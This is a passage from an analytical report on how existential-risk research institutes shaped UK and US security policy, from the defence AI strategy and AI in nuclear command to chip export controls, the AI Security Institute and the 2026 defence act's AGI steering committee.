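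The institutes wanted a definition partly because it would help negotiations move forward, which the ministry feared, so better evidence or a better-written submission would probably not have changed the answer. The minister also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but outsiders can't easily test that assurance without an official definition.

### AI and nuclear command

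Ord proposed that the ministry work out how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, make that promise, and then press for an international agreement. Citing past near misses, he argued that automation would raise the risk of an accidental launch without a benefit large enough to justify it. *Future Proof* added that Britain should publicly renounce cyber operations, including intelligence-gathering, against the nuclear command systems of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

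In its 2022 strategy the Ministry of Defence promised to maintain human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. The wording allows AI to be used at almost any stage before the final decision. For example, software analysing satellite data might wrongly report incoming missiles, and the prime minister would still decide whether to fire, but would be relying on that false report.

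The strategy acknowledges that AI could encourage "machine-speed escalation", but also suggests that better modelling could reduce miscalculation, which may be why the ministry did not want a complete ban. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* records that the Lords committee on AI in weapons called for Britain to lead efforts towards a prohibition. The government responded by repeating its existing promise. *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, also concluded that the response fell short of an absolute prohibition.

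The promise and the appeal to other states partly do what Ord wanted, but they are closer to a recommendation that *Future Proof* quoted from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission wanted the United States to affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. British officials could have taken the idea from the commission, from the institutes or from their own nuclear policy.

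### How existential risk entered the defence strategy

The best evidence of influence on the ministry comes from seven researchers at CLTR, CSER and GovAI. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, wrote that they had given feedback on parts of earlier drafts and had worked with the ministry on how to reduce the risks of military AI. They listed four sets of commitments that reflected their recommendations:

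- to consider extreme and even existential risks;
- to set up rigorous safety checks;
- to promote responsible use of AI abroad;
- to develop better ways of testing AI systems.

Neither a new weapons definition nor a ban on AI in nuclear command was among them.

The first commitment is the most distinctive, because armed forces have their own reasons to want equipment that works and allies who behave responsibly. "Existential risk" is the institutes' own term, and people from the institutes had seen drafts, so they probably had some effect on the text. Confirming whether the phrase was there before they commented would require seeing the drafts.

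The ministry could also have picked up the idea from elsewhere in government, where the institutes were already known. When the Cabinet Office opened its resilience consultation in July 2021, the minister Penny Mordaunt wrote that officials needed to follow the work of "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity", according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. That September the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations. On the same day the government published a National AI Strategy, in which it promised to take seriously the long-term risk from "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning highly capable AI whose aims differ from people's.

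Decisions that followed from the commitment are harder to find. Whittlestone and colleagues asked for an advisory panel on extreme risks from military AI and offered to support it. The ministry already had an AI ethics panel, set up in 2021, which had met six times by early 2024. Its remit was the ethical use of AI in defence, which may require different expertise from spotting a possible catastrophe.

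In March 2024 the ministry and the Foreign Office did commission a short study of a subject the institutes had pressed, how military AI might create strategic risks and opportunities. They gave the work to RAND Europe, part of an organisation that defence ministries have long employed, rather than to one of the institutes.

Later defence documents put more weight on getting AI into service. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses how well the ministry applies its rules on responsible AI, but not the technology's wider impacts. According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, both the Strategic Defence Review and the Defence Industrial Strategy made AI a core component of future warfighting. These documents do little to ease the concern Whittlestone and colleagues raised in 2022, that the ministry's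 wish to move "at pace" would conflict with the time needed to develop new safety checks.

### The National Security Risk Assessment

The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's confidential ranking of the dangers facing Britain. Before the reforms, it covered the next two years. In their joint brief, Ord and the heads of CSER and CLTR asked the government to extend this period "well beyond two years".

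In a summary of its Resilience Framework, the UK Government (2023) said its national risk assessment would look over "a longer timescale", consider several scenarios for each risk and invite more outside challenge. Officials had already updated the assessment on this basis in 2022. The public version, the 2023 National Risk Register, uses a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards but keeps two years for deliberate attacks. A pandemic started deliberately with an engineered pathogen, one of the institutes' main concerns, would therefore still be assessed over two years.

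A five-year horizon is also a modest change for risks that the institutes measure over a century. Based on the nuclear figures that Maas and colleagues cited, it raises the probability an official sees from 2.3% to 5.7%. The government has separately begun to examine chronic risks, which build up slowly, and published a Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025.

Others had also pressed for these changes. Before *Future Proof* appeared, the Integrated Review had mentioned "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" threats, and the government had commissioned an external review of the risk assessment's methods. Ord and CSER gave evidence to the inquiry that produced the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which opens with the pandemic and criticises the assessment for neglecting risks that emerge slowly or are unlikely within two years.

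Covid-19 was probably the strongest argument for reform. A senior official had told the committee that other governments regarded the British assessment as a gold standard. When peers debated the report in January 2023, the opening speaker contrasted that praise with the forecast of up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus and the roughly 211,000 that followed (Parallel Parliament, 2023). After a mistake on that scale, the government would have had to review its methods even if no academic had asked it to.

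Some officials also knew about the weaknesses already. Hilton and Baylon, whose criticisms Ord forwarded to the Lords, had interviewed civil servants who themselves mentioned the tendency to prepare for the last disaster. The institutes can still take some credit for putting the problem in writing and proposing a remedy.

### Who is responsible for extreme risks

The institutes wanted someone in government who could force departments to prepare. In January 2021 Ord proposed a deputy national security adviser for this role, and in June *Future Proof* proposed a Chief Risk Officer, a title many companies use. The officer would assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their plans.

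That December, the Lords committee similarly recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer to head an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, WiredGov reported. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) reports several such calls by April 2022. According to the joint brief from the three institutes, officials were already exploring the three lines of defence, the structure Ord had borrowed from industry.

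Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). They then created the post of Head of Resilience to guide best practice, set guidance and encourage departments to follow standards. The Cabinet Office also set up a resilience directorate for long-term planning and a separate crisis unit for emergency response, according to a minister in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

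The government accepted that someone should coordinate the work, but it gave the Head of Resilience less power than the proposed officer would have had. The Head of Resilience can encourage a department to plan for a solar storm, but can do little if the department prefers to spend the money elsewhere. The proposed officer could have demanded an explanation from the department's minister. The government also created no independent institute to audit the whole system.

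### Biosecurity

*Future Proof* rated the government's attention to biological threats lower than its attention to AI. It criticised the Integrated Review for barely mentioning laboratory leaks and biological weapons. It called for one body to prepare for every kind of biological threat, ideally a new National Centre for Biosecurity.

Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had called for a similar centre in December 2020, but the government did not accept the idea in its March 2021 reply. *Future Proof* revived the proposal soon afterwards and offered a compromise, in which the new UK Health Security Agency would take on the work.

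*Future Proof* proposed a one-off £3 million prize for software that would help doctors identify unknown infections. A laboratory can sequence all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compare it with a database of known pathogens for about £100. The winning software would turn the raw results into something a doctor could use. *Future Proof* argued that such sequencing would have shown at once that Covid-19 was a new relative of SARS.

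The government's new Biological Security Strategy, published in June 2023, promised a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council. *Future Proof* had asked for a Biosecurity Leadership Council two years earlier. The shared name is some evidence of influence, since it would be hard to explain by Covid-19 alone. But Britain already had a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which *Future Proof* suggested as a model, so officials could have chosen the name independently.

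The government had announced a review before *Future Proof* came out, so the report had less influence on the decision to write a new strategy. Maas and colleagues noted in 2021 that the existing strategy already covered laboratory accidents and deliberate harm, so the new strategy's wide scope is not a sign of the report's influence. They thought the existing strategy put too little emphasis on carrying out its promises.

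*Future Proof* recommended that the government require companies to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The guidance that the government issued in October 2024 is voluntary, so someone who wants to build a pathogen can look for a supplier that does not screen.

### The credit claimed for CLTR

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors on where to give, makes the boldest claims about the institutes' influence in Britain. It recommends CLTR, a think tank, for its "proven track record" of influencing policy. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists three areas of success: the defence AI strategy, the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, and the longer horizon for the National Security Risk Assessment together with the new work on chronic risks.

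The defence claim is the best supported, because CLTR's staff described the access they had and named the commitments they welcomed. Founders Pledge overstates the evidence when it says the ministry adopted "many" of CLTR's recommendations. Most of the commitments that match those recommendations are general, and the strategy left out the more demanding proposals in *Future Proof* on weapons and nuclear command.

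The charity says the biosecurity strategy "relied on CLTR's expertise and network" and included its recommendations, but does not say which ones. The leadership council is plausibly one of them. No one can judge whether "relied" is accurate until the Cabinet Office says how it used the advice.

The charity is right that risk assessment changed, but it oversimplifies the change, since the longer horizon does not apply to deliberate attacks. It also does not explain what CLTR contributed that the Lords committee, the external reviewers and the pandemic did not. The Lords inquiry alone received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, according to *Government responds select committee report considering risk assessment and risk planning*, a notice from CSIC, a Cambridge infrastructure research centre.

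These other possible influences are partly connected to CLTR, however. Ord and CSER gave evidence to the Lords inquiry. CLTR gave oral evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy and supported the Institute for Government, another think tank, with a report on extreme risks. A committee that persuaded a minister to act may have taken some of its reasoning from CLTR or its allies, in which case counting only their direct contact with ministers would understate their influence.

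Founders Pledge usually says that CLTR "contributed to" these changes, which is fair. But it was also encouraging donors to fund CLTR's growth from nine staff to fifteen, so it had a reason to mention successes and leave out refusals. Its page does not mention that the institutes also asked for several things they did not get.

### The AI Security Institute

In 2021 *Future Proof* recommended spending £600,000 a year to help the government track progress in AI, and £1.5 million a year to bring in technical experts. Maas and colleagues added that officials should measure the abilities and effects of AI systems continuously instead of occasionally calling in experts. They also recommended outside audits and red-team exercises.

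In 2023 the government set up something much larger, a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute tests powerful models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, and studies whether safeguards work.

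These tasks closely resemble what the researchers had requested, and the institute recruited from the same circle, including Jade Leung, who had contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. But their requests had been public for two years without leading to a body on this scale. By 2023, however, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the heads of leading AI companies were warning ministers about the technology, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted Britain to be the "home of global AI safety regulation". The academic institutes probably did more to supply ideas and staff than to persuade the government to spend the money.

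Security agencies were involved from the beginning. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, although the institute belongs to the civilian science and technology department. In February 2024 the Ministry of Defence said it would keep working closely with the institute to understand threats from the most advanced AI.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a partnership with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and it had tested for biological and cyber risks since its early months.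 The changes mainly made its existing security work more prominent and brought it closer to defence and policing.

In September 2025 CLTR published a report on how ready Britain was for major incidents involving AI, such as damage to critical infrastructure (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Testing a model before release does not prepare a government for an accident or attack afterwards, and four years after *Future Proof*, CLTR was still pressing the government to plan for emergencies it had not yet experienced.

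## American laws, reports and export controls

The clearest American example of research becoming policy is the Biden administration's decision in October 2022 to control chip exports to China. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Matheny founded, had argued in 2019 and 2020 for restricting sales of chipmaking equipment, and some of them later worked on the controls at the White House. But CSET is not an existential-risk institute, and its researchers based their argument on military power, surveillance and human rights rather than human extinction.

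The evidence is weaker in the other cases, and the outside bodies that can be identified were again neighbours of the existential-risk institutes.

| Case | Outside sources | Furthest level of proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | Matheny and RAND | Contact, and possibly a trace of the institutes' ideas |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) | Global Challenges Foundation, then RAND | Trace |
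| Chip export controls (2022) | CSET | Probably a partial effect |
| National Security Commission on AI (2018 to 2021) | Matheny, and three groups concerned with AI risk | Contact |
| Defence act for 2026 | Advocacy groups | An effect that one group claims for itself |

### One paragraph in *Global Trends 2040*

Every four years the National Intelligence Council publishes a study of the forces likely to shape the next two decades. The March 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, has a twelve-page technology chapter whose last paragraph covers existential risk, giving as examples "runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war". The council thought such events hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but said that early planning could provide some resilience. Most of what it wrote about AI concerned jobs, data, privacy and warfare.

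The council cited no source for the paragraph, but its list of four risks may owe something to FHI. Nanotechnology weapons are a less obvious choice than AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and Bostrom and Drexler had both written about nanotechnology. However, the council defined existential threats as those that "could damage life on a global scale", which would include disasters that humanity soon recovered from. It also called the four risks "anthropomorphic" (resembling a person) when it must have meant "anthropogenic" (caused by people). An FHI researcher who saw a draft would probably have corrected both passages.

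The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* thank Matheny for his comments on early drafts and outlines. They also thank a "Jeff Alsott", almost certainly Jeff Alstott, who later directed RAND's technology and security centre. RAND was one of 14 organisations that did research for the project. The council also thanks staff and students at ten universities, all of them American, for discussions.

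FHI, CSER and Ord are not among the contributors the council thanked. The council said it could not thank everyone, so Ord may have helped without credit, or his advice to the council may have concerned something else. Matheny's contact is well established, but the council did not say which chapters he read. As a former director of IARPA, he would have been an obvious reviewer even if he had never worked with FHI.

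The report could not recommend a response to any of these risks because, as Diplomatic Courier's *Global Trends 2040* points out, American intelligence agencies may not offer policy recommendations. It could therefore affect a decision only if someone else used it, as a Senate committee did the following year.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risk on 23 June 2022. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs explained why it supported the bill in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). It relied on a 2021 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, to describe the dangers, which included weapons of mass destruction, climate change and ecological collapse. It also cited *Global Trends 2040*, which says that technology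 can both create and reduce existential risk and that planning gives some resilience.

These citations are evidence that the foundation's work and the council's single paragraph reached the committee. The committee did not cite a university institute or describe a meeting with one. Institute researchers may have spoken to the senators' staff, but the committee's report contains no evidence of it.

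The committee's version of the bill would have required several steps:

- Within 90 days, the president would set up a committee drawn from across government, including the director of national intelligence, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- Within a year, and every ten years afterwards, the president would send Congress an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, after consulting outside experts.
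- Within another 180 days, the president would report on whether the government could keep working through each kind of disaster.
- Officials would add a strategy for protecting civilians to existing emergency plans, on the assumption that several kinds of critical infrastructure had failed.
- The Department of Homeland Security would test the strategy in a national exercise within a year.

The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what all this would cost the agencies.

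In October 2022 supporters proposed adding the act to the defence bill, according to the Congressional Record (2022). Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach smaller measures to it. The act became law as part of the bill on 23 December. According to the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment. The committee had wanted a representative of the president to share the lead, which might have given the work more authority over other departments.

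The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked for help from an analysis centre that RAND runs for the department. Willis and colleagues assessed six hazards over the next 30 years: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt and serious climate change, supervolcanoes, and collisions with asteroids or comets. They also discussed what the results meant for officials who write plans and strategies. The department published the assessment at the end of October 2024, as Pielke reported, 22 months after the act became law.

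The 30-year period is much closer to the institutes' way of thinking than the two to five years in Britain's national risk assessment. At the highest yearly rate that CSER cited for nuclear war, the chance of one is about 30% over 30 years and 5.7% over five. The American assessment also covered, in one document, dangers that different agencies usually handle.

The act had a clear effect: the department commissioned the assessment because Congress required it. Connecting that effect to an existential-risk institute is harder. Matheny was running RAND by the time the act passed, but RAND already ran the department's analysis centre, which gave the department an ordinary reason to choose it. Showing that the assessment changed how the government prepares would require a revised emergency plan, a budget request or an exercise that drew on it.

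### The case for controlling chip equipment

Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, research fellows at CSET, argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020) that the United States and its allies could stop China from making the most advanced chips. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the paper.

Their argument began with the cost of manufacturing. Chipmakers improve their products by shrinking the transistors, the tiny switches that perform calculations, and each generation needs a more expensive factory. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion. In 2019, 94 companies made or planned to make chips with transistors of 180 nanometres or smaller. Only three, one each from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, had reached 5 nanometres or planned to.

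Equipment made up as much as 80% of that cost. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90% of the equipment market, while China produced about 2% of the world's supply. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to mass-produce the smallest transistors. If the three countries refused to sell, China would have nowhere else to buy, and Khan and Flynn thought it would struggle for years to build its own machines.

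Subsidies had not overcome the problem. Between 2014 and 2018, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, received state support worth more than 40% of its revenue, compared with roughly 1% to 3% for the three leading companies. SMIC still made only a small number of chips at 14 nanometres.

Khan and Flynn estimated that equipment controls would reduce Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, measured in wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Measured in transistors, which gives more weight to advanced production, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. The figures are rough, because Khan and Flynn assumed that every factory used its whole capacity for the smallest transistors it could make or planned to make. They also assumed that Chinese companies could not maintain imported machines without foreign help. The precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker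 that halted operations after American controls in 2018 led its foreign suppliers to withdraw their support staff.

They wanted democracies to keep selling the chips themselves to China for peaceful commercial use, but not to its military and surveillance agencies. If commercial sales stopped, they argued, Chinese customers would buy from Chinese factories and help them grow. They wrote that broader controls on chips might be unwise until the equipment controls had worked.

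CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* similarly argued for keeping China dependent on imports of advanced chips. It called for "protect" policies, such as controls on what goes into making chips, and "promote" policies to strengthen US and allied supply chains.

### From CSET to the White House

Khan became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and later advised the commerce secretary on AI, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, also lists his National Security Council post. Before joining CSET, Flynn worked at Oxford as the founding assistant director of GovAI, which was then part of FHI.

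Ben Buchanan, another CSET researcher who joined the White House in 2021, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he arrived with a small group who were convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He named the others as Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Khan and Flynn had thanked Chhabra and Alstott for their help with the 2020 paper, so some of the group had discussed the subject before they entered government.

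According to Buchanan, many of the group had published the theory in 2019 and 2020, and persuading the rest of the government took most of the next two years. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and senior White House staff listened to them when the world was focused on Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and few people cared about AI. Buchanan recalled that Matheny, who was at the White House until June 2022, asked how many other opportunities like this existed. Officials later did something similar with biology equipment.

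The Commerce Department announced the rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted chipmaking equipment and stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, the latter of which CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) describes another provision, which limited the help American citizens and green card holders could give and forced companies to suspend some of their work in China immediately.

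| Subject | Khan and Flynn's proposal | The 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Deny China licences for advanced machines | New restrictions on equipment |
| Chips | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use | No sales of high-end AI chips |
| Expertise | Expected equipment controls to stop foreign experts from helping | Limited what Americans could do |
| Allies | Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | The United States acted first and negotiated with the other two |

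The rule therefore followed the paper on equipment but not on chips. This may have been because of events after Khan and Flynn wrote the paper. Buchanan said he became convinced of the importance of computing power between 2018 and 2020, as researchers found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computing power used to train an AI model and its performance. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in May 2020, gave him more evidence. If computing power mattered that much, China could have bought the chips it needed while the United States waited for equipment controls to work.

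### Other causes of the controls

Donald Trump's first administration had already taken similar steps. It pressed the Dutch government to stop a sale of ASML's most advanced equipment to China, and Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch decision not to renew the export licence. It also restricted the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, described "a continuity of action" between the two administrations.

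The government's own reasons were also military and did not depend on concern about existential risk. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the Commerce Department said the controls were necessary because China was putting vast resources into modernising its forces and using civilian technology for military ends. Buchanan said officials had cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that the policy made sense whether or not anyone expected artificial general intelligence (AGI).

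Researchers from CSET probably made the chip controls earlier and broader. The Biden administration would probably have tightened equipment controls without them, but it is less likely that it would have blocked AI chips in October 2022, the month before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was getting much less attention. The evidence comes mainly from Buchanan, who was describing his own success. But his account fits the dates of the papers and the careers of the people who wrote them, and he gave Sullivan much of the credit.

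Their published papers had a less direct effect. Khan could have made the same argument inside the White House without having published it, although his publications presumably helped him get the job.

### What the controls achieved

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that the 2022 controls left China with few options for buying advanced chips abroad. In December 2024, the best chips Chinese companies could make were about five years behind the top of the market, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). In 2020, Khan and Flynn had described SMIC's most advanced production as five years behind. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the gap was about as large after two years of controls as before them. The controls may still have helped, since Khan and Flynn expected Chinese factories to gain ground if they could keep buying foreign equipment.

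Chinese factories kept buying chipmaking equipment after the controls began. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, cited a chart showing that exports of the equipment to China had doubled since then. He also noted that officials might restrict one factory but not another across the street. Khan and Flynn's forecast of a collapse to 0.2% assumed much stricter controls than these, so it remains untested.

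Buchanan accepted some of the criticism. He said that, given another chance, he would have used a better technical limit for AI chips from the start and acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. A more aggressive approach to chipmaking equipment would have extended American controls to foreign-made machines instead of relying on talks with the Dutch and Japanese. He also thought that a lead in computing power only gives the government time, and is worth nothing if the government does not use that time.

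China's effort to develop its own chip industry began before the 2022 rule, though the rule may have added to it. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates China's turn towards self-reliance to April 2018, when the United States restricted sales to ZTE. Some opponents of the controls nevertheless say that they pushed China to develop the industry.

Policy has since become less consistent. In April 2025 the second Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a less powerful chip that had been on sale throughout 2024 (ChinaTalk, *EMERGENCY POD*). Trump later made deals with Nvidia and AMD. Some officials told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that these deals reflected a lack of expertise in government more than a deliberate change of strategy, because the administration had gutted the National Security Council and other bodies that used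 to guide the policy. One former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Tens of thousands of export licence applications were pending. The researchers' influence had depended on holding posts in such bodies, and it weakened once they and their colleagues were gone.

In December 2025 Trump approved licences for certain advanced chips. In February 2026 Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended the decision, arguing that AI progress had reached a plateau. Rapid progress during 2026 has proved that premise wrong. The paper also does not answer Buchanan's argument, since he thought the controls were worthwhile even if no machine became more capable than people.

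### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act for 2019. Members of Congress appointed 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest, according to HSToday. The commission's *Final Report* lists Matheny as a member. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and the other members included Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Matheny could argue for his views from inside the commission, as could technology executives with quite different interests.

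Three organisations concerned with the dangers of AI also wrote to the commission. They were the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which are independent non-profits, and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, called the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) was a response to a call open to anyone, so it is evidence of only the weakest kind of contact. The Berkeley centre is part of a university, but its purpose is to make AI safe rather than to study existential risks in general.

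FLI had campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* rejected a global ban. The commission judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that the weapons were safe and lawful, and doubted that rival countries had equally strict procedures.

Their recommendations on nuclear weapons were closer to what the institutes wanted. They wanted the next American Nuclear Posture Review to include the promise of human control that *Future Proof* had quoted. They admitted that nobody could verify such promises from the United States, Russia or China. But a country that worries less about rivals automating their weapons has less reason to automate its own. Unlike Ord, who wanted Britain to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, they accepted it in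 early-warning systems, where it might help rule out false alarms.

Much of the commission's advice became policy. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements closely resemble the commission's advice, but its members had described human authorisation as existing American policy. Their advice may have encouraged officials to state the policy publicly and raise it with China, without changing how the United States would decide to launch.

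The commission also recommended official talks with China about how military AI could escalate a crisis by accident. The United States already had a channel for such subjects with Russia, but China had resisted a similar arrangement for nearly a decade. The commission wanted to explain in these talks why rigorous testing matters, and to agree on testing standards with allies. It also favoured research into ways to verify compliance with a future agreement on AI weapons without revealing how the weapons work. Its plan therefore combined competition with China and cooperation on safety. The inclusion of these proposals does not show which of the 15 members argued for them, so they cannot be credited to Matheny.

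### Advanced AI in the defence act for 2026

In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI reports that the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were to lead it. The committee's work includes forecasting how AI will develop, tracking rival countries' progress and proposing ways to reduce the risks.

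The committee must examine several technologies as possible routes to AGI, including the most advanced current models, "world models" that represent how an environment behaves, software that acts on its own, and computer hardware modelled on the brain (DefenseScoop, 2025). Lawfare notes that the act does not define AGI, so the committee has some freedom to decide what it is preparing for.

The act also addresses systems already in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1533, which creates a team to set standards for how the Pentagon tests and buys AI models. Section 1534 creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computer systems where staff can train and experiment with models. The National Security Agency must also write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and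 sabotage by other countries.

By 2025 the leading AI companies were openly trying to build AGI, so Congress could have included it in a defence act without any prompting from FHI and its neighbours, which had written about it for years. A Senate bill that July had proposed the committee under the more direct name of the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, with the same April deadline, according to LegisTrack's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025).

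The most direct claim of influence comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, it says it helped to keep section 1533 in the act during the final negotiations between the House and the Senate, and it praises the steering committee as a step towards managing future risks. *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, lists the same committee alongside calls for the military to adopt AI faster. Support for the committee therefore did not depend on one view of AI's dangers. Neither group is a university institute.

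The steering committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. If the committee consulted university researchers, its report may be the first public evidence that it did.

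## Exercises and surveys with security officials

The researchers who shaped the chip controls spent months or years in government, but most officials who meet existential-risk researchers do so for a day or less, at a workshop, course or game. The organisers usually write up these events, so they are easy to document.

### Workshops in Helsinki, Oxford and Geneva

Finland's foreign ministry paid researchers in Oxford to work out how diplomacy could reduce existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked on the project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. FHI wrote that it wanted to bring the subject to other governments through diplomatic networks. In Helsinki, its researchers spent a full day with several government agencies, then held meetings at the president's office and with groups working on policy planning and arms control.

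There were three workshops, some in Oxford and some at the ministry. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped narrow over 100 proposals to three, according to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute (2017). One was to develop rules for research on geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The others were to plan and rehearse for severe engineered pandemics, and to build international support for reducing existential risk.

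Proposals that dealt directly with existential risk often received lower ratings. One such proposal was to persuade a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser. The Future of Humanity Institute suggested that the ratings might reflect the participants' expertise or the early stage of strategies for reducing existential risk. A foreign ministry would also find it easier to start talks on research rules than to persuade another country to build up a stockpile.

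The full report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), thanks the ministry for its advice and funding. Finnish officials therefore helped shape the recommendations, so if a later Finnish policy matched one of them, the idea could have come from the officials.

The report also thanks the staff and students of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains officials. On 19 and 20 January 2017 the centre held a course on foresight and existential risk for people from national departments, international organisations and think tanks. *CSER at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy* records that Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) spoke there about how governments get scientific advice, and that Anders Sandberg of FHI also taught. Teaching a course lets researchers reach many officials at once, but gives them less chance to help with a particular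 decision.

### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

In February 2017 researchers from FHI and CSER led a two-day workshop in Oxford on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published a year later, set out the dangers to computer systems, physical safety and politics. Its 26 authors included people from the AI company OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a Washington defence think tank).

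They made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent misuse.
- AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
- The field should borrow methods from subjects with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
- A wider range of experts and affected groups should join the discussion.

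Security bodies could accept all four recommendations without changing much. An intelligence agency that hires AI specialists to study cyber-attacks is following the first, but it would need those specialists even if the report didn't exist. Better evidence of the report's influence would be an agency changing how it warns companies about dangerous research and citing the report as the reason.

Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote the 2018 recommendations, later helped make CSET's case for controlling chipmaking equipment, but that was a separate argument.

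### How *Intelligence Rising* works

Shahar Avin's game about AI competition began in July 2017, when he visited the Future of Humanity Institute from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and played out possible AI futures with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page there. The session "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. At first the game had almost no rules. Players could try anything, and an expert facilitator described the consequences.

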